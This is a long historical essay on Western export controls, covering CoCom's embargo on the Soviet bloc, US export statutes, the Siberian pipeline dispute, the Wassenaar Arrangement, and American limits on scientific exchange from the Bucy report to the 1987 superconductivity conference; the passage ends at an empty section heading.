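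Economists have better data on trade disruptions in the early 1800s, while the ban was in force. Between 1807 and 1815, an American embargo, import limits and then war reduced US imports of manufactured goods. Davis and Irwin (2026), in *Trade disruptions and early US industrialization*, found that this did not speed up American industrialization overall, although it may have temporarily shifted resources from industries such as shipbuilding into cotton textiles. Réka Juhász studied the same period in France and found that mechanised cotton spinning grew more in the regions that the Napoleonic blockade shielded best from British competition. Both disruptions protected local producers from British goods. The export ban withheld machinery from foreign producers but left them competing with British cloth and yarn, so neither study measures the ban's effect.

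## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc and the dispute over civilian goods, 1949 to 1994

In November 1949 the United States and six West European countries secretly agreed on a system for withholding the same goods from the communist states. They ran it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris from January 1950 until March 1994. Britain's ban on exporting machinery had bound only British firms, so foreign buyers could turn to Belgian or French machine makers. CoCom's members included most of the countries that could supply advanced industrial goods, so Soviet buyers had far fewer alternative suppliers.

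CoCom's members agreed from the start not to sell weapons to the Soviet Union, but they never agreed about civilian goods. Many American officials and legislators wanted to withhold anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, a policy known as economic warfare. Most allied governments wanted a strategic embargo limited to goods with a direct military use. The dispute lasted for most of CoCom's existence, and from 1962 to 1969 American law openly provided for economic warfare.

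### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter of a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for the US Congress. Members followed rules they had all accepted, and each applied them under its own law. The first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Canada, Denmark, Norway and West Germany joined in 1950 and Japan in 1953, and by the end CoCom had 17 members. Secrecy made membership easier for governments whose voters might have objected. Italy, where the Communist Party won nearly a third of the vote, was especially reluctant to admit it belonged, even though CoCom's president was Italian.

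Members kept three lists. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little argument. The industrial list covered civilian goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Members could sell the most sensitive of these goods only if all members agreed, and others only up to a fixed quantity. They could sell the rest if they monitored the buyer's use and reported the sale.

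A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to request an exception. CoCom delegates considered these requests every week, and any one of them could block a sale. They approved nearly all of them, refusing 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. These figures probably make CoCom look more lenient than it was, since firms had little reason to apply for a sale they expected someone to veto. Europeans thought the United States was hypocritical because it objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977 but also made about half of all requests. It made so many largely because American firms led the world in computers, which accounted for 63% of the value of the exceptions approved that year.

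CoCom could not punish anyone. A government that wanted to go ahead with a sale the committee had refused could declare a "national interest exception", which members did about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward sales away from the committee and settled them in private high-level talks, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

Firms that broke the rules answered only to national courts. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway evaded their governments' controls to sell the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Bown (2020) recounts in *Export Controls* that Congress wanted to add American sanctions to the penalties Japan and Norway had already imposed. The Reagan administration resisted, partly because it feared that allies would leave the embargo's voluntary committee if the punishments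 were too severe.

American aid held the committee together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that knowingly let embargoed goods go to the communist bloc could lose its aid. No president ever cut off aid under the act, and presidents often granted waivers for European sales. By 1955 trade with the East was worth about $2.5 billion and American aid $2.0 billion, so the threat had lost much of its force. Even so, OTA found in 1979 that officials in West Germany, Japan and, with more reservations, France still considered CoCom useful.

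### Economic warfare or a narrow embargo

Supporters of economic warfare argued that the line between civilian and military goods meant little in a planned economy. The Soviet government decided where steel, fuel and engineers went, so an imported fertiliser plant could free resources for building tanks. The policy also cost the United States little, because it traded much less with the Soviet bloc than Western Europe did.

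Controlling some civilian goods also had a purely military rationale. In the early 1950s NATO decided to rely on better technology to strengthen its forces. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the control of dual-use technology to that decision, since the strategy only worked if the Soviet Union did not get the same technology. Someone who accepted this argument could oppose selling the Soviet Union precision machine tools without caring how fast its economy grew.

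Most allied governments accepted the military case for export controls but rejected economic warfare, largely because of geography and trade. West Germany in particular had long-standing commercial ties with the East, and in 1979 its officials described technology exports as good business that also improved relations with communist countries. French officials wanted to protect jobs that depended on exports, and some dismissed CoCom as a relic of the cold war. They preferred general guidelines that would let each government judge individual sales. Japan had joined while it depended on American aid and military protection, and it followed the American lead into the 1960s. Later it used the CoCom list as an excuse to refuse when China or the Soviet Union pressed it for ships or aircraft with military value.

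The allies also doubted that economic warfare would work. Officials in several countries told OTA that no Western state had a monopoly on any technology, so the Soviet Union would buy elsewhere whatever one state refused to sell. Others thought trade made the Soviet Union dependent on the West, while an embargo would push it to become self-sufficient. The allies preferred to sell, but few had a plan for using the leverage that trade would give them.

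The embargo list grew from about 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the war, British prime minister Winston Churchill pressed for a much shorter list. Members cut it from 265 items to 170 in 1954, and from 181 to 118 in 1958. It had grown back to 161 by 1965, then fell slowly to 149 in 1976. CoCom never published the list, so these figures are estimates that Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre made from national lists and interviews. They are also a crude measure, because a single item might cover a whole class of machinery, but the 1954 and 1958 cuts each removed more than a third of the list, a far larger share than any review in the next two decades.

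Even after these cuts, the United States restricted more goods than its European allies did. In 1972 it controlled 495 classes of goods jointly with its allies and another 461 by itself. It also claimed authority over American goods after their first sale. A French firm that wanted to resell an American component to Poland needed a licence from Washington, and could wait months for an answer while a competitor pursued the same contract.

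These delays made the allies suspect that the United States was using security controls to protect its own firms. In 1975, for example, the United States and Britain objected to West Germany's plan to build a $600 million nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad, citing inspections and security. The project collapsed the following year, officially over electricity supplies to West Berlin, but some Europeans blamed commercial rivalry because the American firm Westinghouse was reportedly interested in the contract. OTA notes that the charge may have been entirely unfounded, and blocking the German sale through CoCom would have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell reactors to the Soviet Union too. But American controls covered so many civilian goods that allies could nearly always find a commercial motive for them.

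### Economic potential in American law

Four American statutes show when a rival's economic strength was a lawful reason to refuse an export. In the *Export Control Act of 1949*, Congress warned about exporting materials without regard to their "potential military significance". It allowed the president to restrict exports for three purposes: to keep scarce goods at home, to further foreign policy, and to watch over exports that mattered to national security. The act did not mention a rival's economy, but the national security purpose was vague enough to cover civilian goods that would strengthen Soviet industry, and officials interpreted it broadly.

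Concern about shortages may have shaped the US Export Control Act of 1949 as much as concern about the Soviet Union did. A review in Phenomenal World criticises Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls for tying the Act too closely to the Cold War. President Truman also wanted controls to keep prices down after the Second World War, and the debate that nearly defeated the bill was about edible fats and oils.

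Congress explicitly wrote economic warfare into export law in July 1962. *Public Law 87-515* (1962) required the government to refuse any export that the president found would contribute significantly to the "military or economic potential" of a threatening nation, to the detriment of American security and welfare. The contribution could be purely economic. This is an unusually clear case of a law allowing restrictions in order to limit another country's power, although it may not have changed many decisions, since officials were already refusing a wide range of civilian goods.

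The Export Administration Act, which replaced the old law at the end of 1969, dropped the economic ground for restricting exports. It covered only exports that would contribute significantly to a country's "military potential", and Congress declared that it wanted more trade with most countries. By then the Senate Banking Committee had concluded that the United States could no longer hold back Soviet development, because the Soviet Union could get what it wanted elsewhere. American exporters complained that they were losing business to Europe and Japan, and the country had a growing balance of payments deficit. Opponents in the Senate replied that the Soviet Union was more dangerous than it had been in 1949.

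| Law | Security ground for refusing an export | Did a rival's economic potential count? | Goods the rival could buy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 Act | Potential military significance | Not mentioned | No specific rule |
| 1962 amendment | Military or economic potential | Yes | No specific rule |
| 1969 Act | Military potential | No | From 1972, the government had to lift purely American controls unless security required them |
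| 1979 Act | Military potential | No | Controls had to end unless the president overrode the rule |

Congress kept the military test in the *Export Administration Act of 1979* and strengthened the rules on foreign availability. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a controlled country could get enough of a comparable product elsewhere, the government could no longer require a licence for it. The president could still require one on national security grounds, but the government then had to publish the reasons and the estimated economic cost.

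The 1979 Act also shifted attention from products to the means of making them. Congress told the Defense Department to list critical technologies, emphasizing design and manufacturing know-how and "keystone" production equipment. Several CoCom allies objected to this approach because their laws let them control equipment but not the sale of knowledge.

An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes military advantage as the core aim of American export controls since 1949. This fits the wording of the Acts of 1949, 1969 and 1979, but it leaves out the seven and a half years when a contribution to economic potential was enough to justify restricting an export. Even after 1969, presidents could stop civilian exports without showing any military effect, because all of these laws also let them restrict trade for foreign policy reasons.

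### When the buyer could go elsewhere

The United States usually imposed foreign policy controls without its allies' agreement. GAO, the audit office of Congress, pointed out in 1979 that the buyer could then switch to a supplier in another country. In July 1978, for example, President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French firm eventually got the contract.

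In November 1962 the American government tried to delay the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe, by stopping its allies from selling large-diameter steel pipe to the Soviet Union. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany, which depended heavily on American support, forced its firms to cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling similar pipe. The Soviet Union also expanded its own pipe-making industry, and the pipeline opened only about a year late. The embargo had a military argument, since the pipeline supplied Soviet troops, but many Europeans suspected that American oil companies were trying to keep cheap Soviet oil out of Western Europe.

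Some European officials told OTA in 1979 that withholding wheat would hurt the Soviet Union more than withholding technology, because the Soviets could always build some kind of machine but could not undo a bad harvest. In January 1980, the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the lost American grain, but Argentina did not, and it signed a five-year supply agreement with the Soviet Union.

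The grain embargo ended in April 1981, but American farmers never recovered their old position in the Soviet market. According to the US International Trade Commission, the American share of Soviet grain imports fell from almost three-quarters in the late 1970s to less than one-fifth in 1982/83. Total American grain exports rose during the embargo because other countries bought American grain to replace what their usual suppliers were now sending to the Soviet Union. Grain is not a technology, and exchange rates and harvests also affected these figures. Still, they show that a large buyer can easily find new suppliers for a standard product and may be reluctant to return to the old one.

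### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1981 to 1982

The worst dispute within the alliance was over a pipeline to carry natural gas some 4,500 kilometres from Urengoy in Siberia to the Czechoslovak border, and from there to Western Europe. To push the gas along, the Soviet Union ordered powerful turbines from AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, all of which used rotors made by General Electric in the United States. A French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same rotors under a General Electric licence. European banks, with government backing, lent the Soviet Union much of the money, which it planned to repay by selling gas.

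The Reagan administration had opposed the project from the beginning because it worried that gas sales would earn the Soviet government billions of dollars a year in Western currency, and that European countries would become too dependent on Soviet gas to resist Soviet pressure. Both concerns were about power rather than weapons. But when the administration restricted the equipment on 29 December 1981, it cited the declaration of martial law in Poland two weeks earlier, for which it held the Soviet Union partly responsible. It used its foreign policy powers under the 1979 Act, so it did not have to show that the turbines would contribute to Soviet military potential.

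The December order stopped General Electric from shipping more rotors and Caterpillar from selling pipe-laying machines. Komatsu of Japan took over the business Caterpillar lost. European firms still had some American rotors in stock, and Alsthom could make more. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The new order applied to contracts these companies had already signed.

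European governments refused to accept that an American order could govern companies on their territory. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several firms, including John Brown, from complying. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had built for the pipeline. When the first of them left Le Havre in August, the US Commerce Department barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology. It later imposed similar penalties on the other European firms that delivered equipment. Dresser France had signed its contract lawfully but had to disobey one government or the other. European governments were also angry that Reagan had just extended the agreement to sell American grain to the Soviet Union, which meant that his policy hurt their workers but spared American farmers.

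Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. The allies' main concession was to study energy and credit policy together and to strengthen CoCom, and France denied that it had agreed to anything in exchange. Meanwhile the Soviet Union had given the pipeline priority and begun installing its own, less reliable turbines. It finished laying the line in 1983, and gas began to reach France at the start of 1984, about when the contracts required. Some compressor stations came into use later, but the early deliveries needed only part of the pipeline's capacity, and older pipelines had room to spare. The controls made the project more expensive and caused a serious quarrel among allies without noticeably delaying the gas.

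### Costs and effects

In the best-known estimate, a National Academies panel reported in 1987 that the controls had cost the United States about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The $9.3 billion was only around 0.2% of American output, and most of it came from lost sales to other non-communist countries. Foreign buyers who might want to resell American equipment could avoid the licensing system by choosing a different supplier.

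No comparable figure exists for the allies, but their losses were probably modest too. In 1979, OTA asked officials and business people whether things would be different without CoCom. Those in Europe and Japan generally said they would be, but not by much. Governments would still have restricted military technology. The Soviet bloc had few goods to sell in exchange for Western imports, and its bureaucracy put off many potential sellers. One computer executive said he would have turned down an offer to build a computer in Sverdlovsk even without CoCom.

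It is much harder to say how far the embargo slowed Soviet technology. The Foreign Service Journal finds little hard evidence from the time or since. A CIA report in 1986 estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one and had narrowed the gap by importing Western technology. But the CIA judged export controls only "possibly" a factor in the gap, and blamed poor production and management more. James Noren, a CIA economist, later recalled that the agency was generally pessimistic about the controls, because the United States often failed to get other countries to join them and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

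Soviet industry also struggled to use the technology it did obtain. The economist Morris Bornstein concluded in 1985 that this was why Western technology had raised productivity only modestly. Xerox, for example, sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that many stood unused and that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. As with the stolen centrifuge designs, access was not enough, so the embargo probably deprived the Soviet economy of less than its supporters hoped. A more flexible economy would have gained more from the same imports, so an embargo would have hurt it more.

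The evidence that the embargo mattered is mostly indirect. The Soviet Union put considerable effort into stealing and smuggling Western technology, which it would hardly have done if the embargo had been meaningless. Buying through front companies also costs more than buying openly, and the buyer gets no training or spare parts. These disadvantages would have mattered most for complex equipment such as chip-making machines, which few countries could supply. For standard products such as steel pipe and grain, the embargo mainly changed who made the sale. This suggests that the narrow embargo had better prospects than economic warfare, though more because the goods it covered had few suppliers than because they had military uses.

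CoCom became stricter for a time in the 1980s. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. The allies cooperated more readily after the invasion than they had over pipe exports in 1962.

### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom ended because its members no longer had a common enemy. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Western governments were soon offering Russia money and advice to help rebuild its economy. CoCom tried to adapt by shortening its industrial list in 1990 and 1991. The National Academies proposed replacing the embargo with a much shorter list of goods, whose sale members would normally approve if they could verify how the buyer used them. But Russia objected to remaining the target of an embargo while Western governments treated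 it as a partner. In November 1993 the members agreed to close the committee by 31 March 1994. In April 1994 Congress deleted from the Export Administration Act a finding, recorded in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), that acquisitions of sensitive technology had enhanced the Soviet bloc's "military-industrial capabilities".

The members kept their control lists while they negotiated a successor. At the end of 1995, they and other states agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which by Bown's count had 33 founding members, including Russia. With Russia as a member, the arrangement could not be an embargo against it, and the members could not agree on another target. The United States wanted to concentrate on Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but other governments would not name them as targets. Under its founding text, the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states.

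The members gave up the veto over each other's exports for a similar reason. In CoCom, the veto had covered sales to a few communist countries that every member distrusted. If Wassenaar had kept it, the United States could have blocked a French sale to almost any country outside the group, and Russia could have blocked an American one. Each government therefore decides on its own exports and reports some of them to the others. One of the criteria for listing a product is whether countries outside the arrangement already supply it.

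Some writers now want to bring back parts of CoCom. Macartney (2023) argues in *Evolving Threats, Un-evolving Solutions* that the refusal to single out states gave Russia more access to Western technology, which helped its military. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) calls for a new CoCom against China that is effectively enforced and focuses on dual-use technologies. It acknowledges that the task is far more complex now because China is deeply integrated into the world economy. The Soviet bloc traded relatively little, so embargoing it cost little. Western countries would lose far more trade from a similarly broad embargo on China.

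## American limits on scientific exchange, 1976 to 1987

CoCom's lists mainly covered physical goods. In the mid-1970s American officials grew more worried about the knowledge foreign visitors could pick up in laboratories and factories. Over the next decade the government applied export law to conversations with foreigners, pressed scientists to withdraw conference papers, and asked universities to help restrict some visitors, citing Soviet military strength. In 1987, however, it invited only people working in the United States to a conference on superconductors because it was concerned about commercial competition from Japan, an ally.

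### The Bucy report

The case for controlling knowledge instead of products came from a Pentagon advisory group chaired by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. Its 1976 report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy report. Four subcommittees, with many members from companies such as Boeing, General Electric and Intel, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that controls should focus on design and manufacturing know-how, or "the detail of how to do things".

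A country that learns to design and make computers can build as many as it wants and improve on them, while a country that buys a computer gets only the use of that one. The task force thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how it was made. It also pointed out that a government can never take back know-how once another country has learned it.

Bucy's task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. The most effective were those in which the seller actively taught the buyer, such as building a complete factory and handing it over, licensing a process with extensive training, or holding technical exchanges over several years. Trade exhibits and sales brochures came last, and selling a product without operating or maintenance data ranked only a little higher. The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, but its four subcommittees had agreed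 closely on it. It proposed freeing most products from control, except those of direct military use, and watching the teaching much more carefully, which was the reverse of Britain's machinery ban. It also wanted to control "keystone" equipment, the specialised machines that complete a production line.

How long a control could preserve a lead depended on the kind of advance. When two countries were improving the same technology in small steps, the gap would narrow even with controls, because the country behind gained from its own work and from what leaked out of the leading country. A control could preserve the lead longer after a revolutionary advance, because only a few people knew how to reproduce it. The task force wanted the government to withhold every key element of such advances from communist and neutral countries, and from most allies unless they could be trusted not to pass them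 on.

The Bucy report's stated concern was military, and it treated allies mainly as routes by which technology might reach communist countries. But it opens with a fear about trade, in a passage attributed to Lenin about capitalism spreading its technology abroad and so creating foreign competitors that beat it in world markets. According to the review in Phenomenal World, there was also a bureaucratic motive. The Defense Department had lost money after the Vietnam War and had little say over trade in chips, and Bucy's proposals would have given it more.

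The task force said less about universities. It thought manufacturing know-how mattered far more than applied research. It did not study scientific exchanges between governments, but it wanted officials to monitor them, and it called for better control over the training of communist countries' citizens in American laboratories.

The Defense Department adopted the know-how approach in 1977, and Congress put it into the 1979 Act. Bucy's group had wanted a short list of critical technologies, but the resulting list ran to about 700 pages. Part of it was classified, so some of the people who had to comply with it could not read all of it.

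### How a conversation became an export

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes how export law applied to knowledge. Under the Commerce Department's rules for civilian and dual-use technology, a person in the United States exported technical data by releasing it knowing that it would leave the country. Showing a foreigner a piece of equipment could count as a release, and so could a conversation. Under the State Department's rules for military technology, disclosure to a foreign national was an export even if it happened inside the United States.

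The present deemed export rule no longer depends on whether the data will leave the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR 734.13* (2016), any release to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an engineering professor teaches a visiting researcher to run a controlled chip-making process, the lesson requires a licence if sending the instructions to the visitor's country would require one, even if the visitor never goes home. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

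In 1982 most university work was exempt from licensing. Anyone could share published information, speak at an open conference or teach an ordinary course. But the teaching exemption did not cover contract research directly and significantly related to industrial design or production, a category that included a growing share of work in microelectronics. Universities seldom applied for licences. The State Department handled 35,800 applications in fiscal year 1981, and its officials guessed that universities submitted at most five to ten a year. A researcher who misjudged the exemption and wilfully broke the Commerce rules risked a fine of $250,000 and ten years in prison.

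The Constitution also limited the government's power to restrict scientific exchange. American courts are hostile to rules that require permission before speaking, and scientific speech appears to have full protection. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld the military export rules, but only for technical data significantly and directly related to items on the munitions list. Justice Department lawyers advised that applying the rules more widely might often be unconstitutional. The government had more freedom to impose limits when it paid for the research, because it could write restrictions into the contract, or when a foreign visitor needed a visa.

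### Papers, visitors and letters

The Reagan administration wanted to reduce Soviet access to American research, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) listed influencing the academic community among its proposed measures. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" that sucked up patents, blueprints and know-how. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that scientific exchanges were not reciprocal.

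The largest intervention took place at an optics symposium in San Diego in 1982. Only days beforehand, the Defense Department told many speakers that their unclassified papers might violate export rules or their research contracts. Soviet and East European visitors were attending, and officials worried about subjects such as laser communications and infrared optics. Some officials went to the meeting to warn speakers in person. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. According to the National Academies, most of these came from government employees or from work the Defense Department had funded, so the department could have reviewed them months earlier. Talks are also a poor way to pass on know-how. The Bucy task force had not ranked conference papers, but it had advised against spending much effort on controlling comparable channels such as trade exhibits.

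The government also denied permission for some foreign visits at short notice, detained some foreign students on their way home, and asked universities to help enforce limits on where foreign scientists and students could go on campus. From January 1982 the Commerce Department sent 40 letters to professors hosting scholars from restricted countries, when it thought a visitor might learn something that required a licence. Reportedly, every such visitor then received only exempt information. Cryptographers accepted a voluntary arrangement to send their papers to the National Security Agency when they submitted them to a journal. The agency had reviewed about 50 by 1982 and settled its few objections by negotiation.

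By 1985 the dispute had reached supercomputers. The magazine Physics Today counted at least 17 that academics in the United States could use. None was closed to foreign researchers, but the White House and the Pentagon were considering restrictions. That December, Physics Today printed a protest calling limits on unclassified university machines "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom".

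### The Corson panel's evidence

In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academies panel to decide whether scientific communication was a danger. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. Intelligence agencies gave the whole panel secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearances met with the agencies twice more.

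The panel's main figures came from Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA. He attributed about 70% of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union had acquired to Soviet and East European intelligence services. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications, and only "a small percentage" came from exchanges by scientists and students (Inman 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*). The panel looked for cases in which open scientific communication had directly caused a serious loss and found none. By contrast, the losses that the National Academies documented in microelectronics alone included hundreds of Western machines for growing crystals, making circuit masks and testing finished chips.

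This evidence was weaker than it appears. The 70% figure describes who collected the technology, not where they found it. Soviet intelligence services also used open sources and gave assignments to some visiting scientists, so some of what they collected could have come through universities. The "small percentage" was an official's summary, and the agencies had not yet organised their records to show how much each channel contributed. The committee studying the problem had started work only in late 1981.

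In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, the six cleared members (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) wrote that intelligence agencies had concentrated on espionage and illegal trade and had not specifically looked at open communication. Finding a loss through universities was a "needle in the haystack" problem, because someone would have to trace an idea from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon. The subpanel had seen no meaningful data on how well the Soviet Union moved what it collected into military use.

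The agencies had records of misbehaviour by visitors. Some had worked outside their agreed field or evaded travel limits, and one or two had clearly broken the law. Deutch and colleagues found no significant military consequences from any of this. They also noticed that some intelligence officers regarded heavy library use as suspicious, although most American researchers use libraries heavily too.

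The panel's reassuring finding also calls for caution because exchange visitors were already being vetted. Since the mid-1950s a government committee, COMEX, had screened visitors from communist countries. It formally reviewed about 7% of the programmes it screened and judged about a third of those, or just over 2% of the total, to pose significant problems. It usually asked for a change in the visitor's programme and let the exchange go ahead. Deutch and colleagues attributed the small losses partly to this vetting. The panel therefore had fair evidence that universities leaked little under the existing limits, but could not tell how much they would have leaked without them.

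### Security by accomplishment

The panel concluded that the United States would be safer relying on staying ahead, a strategy it called "security by accomplishment", than on secrecy. It accepted that the Soviet Union would learn from American publications. But American industry could absorb new technology faster, so the same discovery would benefit the United States more.

Restrictions would also slow American research. Scientists find errors by exposing their work to critics, and they often solve a problem with a method from an unrelated field. The best students might avoid subjects in which they could not publish. Secrecy would also delay other countries only a little. The panel thought the most important thing to know about a technology was often that it was possible, and every government knew this about the atomic bomb once the United States had used one. The Soviet Union could also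 get technology from Western Europe, Japan or neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that American intelligence identified more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents that Soviet agents had acquired in the five years to 1982, most of them by way of Western Europe and Japan.

The panel had no measurement of how much openness contributed to American strength. Its most striking example was the transistor, about which American researchers shared information freely in the early 1950s. The panel credited this openness with the country's lead in electronics and computers. That is plausible, but the military's large orders for early chips could also explain much of the lead.

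The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of its conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with a short path from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be a dual-use technology involving production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage. And the United States had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls. Some microelectronics met all four conditions, but research on monoclonal antibodies offered no military advantage, and aerodynamics was developing too slowly.

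For the few projects that met the panel's conditions but did not need to be secret, the National Academies suggested written agreements. These could bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on the project, or give the funding agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript but no power to veto it. A control based on the balance of power would not have met the third condition, so researchers could freely share a discovery whose only expected effect was to make the Soviet economy richer in twenty years.

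### NSDD-189

The presidents of several research universities told the government that it should classify any information it needed to protect. President Reagan largely accepted this in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, dated 21 September 1985. The directive still provides the basic definition of protected research.

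NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. The results of federally funded fundamental research at universities, colleges and laboratories stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. The directive therefore did not include the Corson panel's middle category of research that was unclassified but still subject to limits.

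The directive barred agencies from restricting unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this a loophole. The memorandum sent to cabinet members with the directive emphasised that agencies kept their legal powers over unclassified information, and did not mention the need for openness. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in Physics Today, was more favourable and treated the directive as a milestone in a debate that had begun with the Bucy report. The export regulations later adopted a similar definition of fundamental research, and the exemption became known as the fundamental research exclusion. In 2001 the national security adviser confirmed in the *Condoleezza Rice Letter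 on NSDD 189* that the directive remained in effect.

A test based on publication is easier to apply than one based on danger, because a university knows whether it intends to publish but can only guess how a discovery will be used. It also protects research of great military or economic value if scientists in the field normally publish. And it gives universities a reason to refuse sponsors who want to approve papers in advance, since work done on those terms may no longer count as fundamental.

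### Japan as a security problem

By 1986 Japanese companies had the largest share of the world market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip. Japan was an American ally and a member of CoCom, and nobody expected it to use American technology against the United States in a war. American officials still came to see its market share as a security matter because the armed forces now depended on technology that companies developed for civilian customers. Profits from those customers paid for research on the next generation of chips. If Japanese firms took the market, American firms would have less to spend on research, and the weapons that used their chips would eventually suffer.

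John Krige and Mario Daniels write in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that national security expanded in this period to include "economic security". William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, later explained the reasoning when he said that a second-class commercial satellite industry would mean a second-class military one.

This military argument depends on several economic steps, each of which can fail. An American firm might not spend its extra profits on research, and the armed forces might be able to buy good chips from an ally. The argument also has no obvious limit, since almost any advanced industry sells something that an army uses. Phenomenal World's reviewer thinks Krige and Daniels separate the military and economic periods too neatly, because officials had both motives throughout. The Bucy report's opening passage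 about foreign competitors fits that view.

Most of the measures against Japan concerned markets and ownership. A 1986 agreement promised American chip makers a share of sales in Japan. The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 let the government review and block foreign investments, and the Reagan administration used it mainly against Japanese firms. European companies were also suspicious of American controls. A 1984 internal memo at the British computer maker ICL criticized American "technological imperialism" and suggested that security controls were keeping American firms ahead of their Western competitors.

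### The superconductivity conference of 1987

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but until 1986 they worked only at temperatures close to absolute zero. That year two European physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich found a ceramic that worked at a higher temperature. Groups in Tokyo and Houston confirmed the result in December. Engineers began to talk of cheaper power transmission, faster computers and levitating trains, and some experts predicted a market of $20 billion a year by 2000.

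On 28 and 29 July 1987 the White House held a Federal Conference on Commercial Applications of Superconductivity in Washington. President Reagan and Clayton Yeutter, the US trade representative, both spoke, and Yeutter dwelt on the challenge from Japan. Kamper and Clark (1987), in *Superconductivity*, put attendance at about 1,500. The organisers had invited only people working in the United States, and many newspapers reported that they had excluded foreigners.

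William Graham, the president's science adviser, denied this. According to Physics Today's *Reagan hails new age of superconductivity at 'pep rally'* (1987), he said that nobody had checked passports and that the invitations went to the people the government wanted to reach. He said he had wanted "a domestic forum" and that the speakers were not reporting research. Physics Today agreed that foreign observers would have learned little, apart from how determined the government was.

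Foreign embassies and scientific societies complained that the United States was abandoning its tradition of open meetings. Paul Chu, the Chinese-born leader of the Houston group, said it was a shame to reduce the flow of information and that everybody could lose in the long run. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Japan superconductor race is on* quoted Robert Park of the American Physical Society, who warned that secrecy "could strangle this infant technology in its crib". A Du Pont research director told C&EN (1987), a chemistry magazine, that he was put off by the "day-after-Pearl-Harbor mood".

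At the conference, Reagan also proposed changing the Freedom of Information Act so that agencies could withhold scientific and technical data from government laboratories if the data was commercially valuable and its release could harm American economic interests, even if it had no military use. He proposed this restriction for openly economic reasons, less than two years after his administration had promised in NSDD-189 to keep fundamental research open.

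Fears of a huge Japanese programme on the new superconductors were exaggerated. Japan's trade ministry and science agency together asked for about $41 million for the following year. American agencies were spending about $33 million in fiscal 1987, and Reagan promised another $150 million from the Defense Department over three years. Roland Schmitt of General Electric, who had visited Japan that spring, told the conference that the two countries were reacting in the same way.

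### Who gains more from exchange

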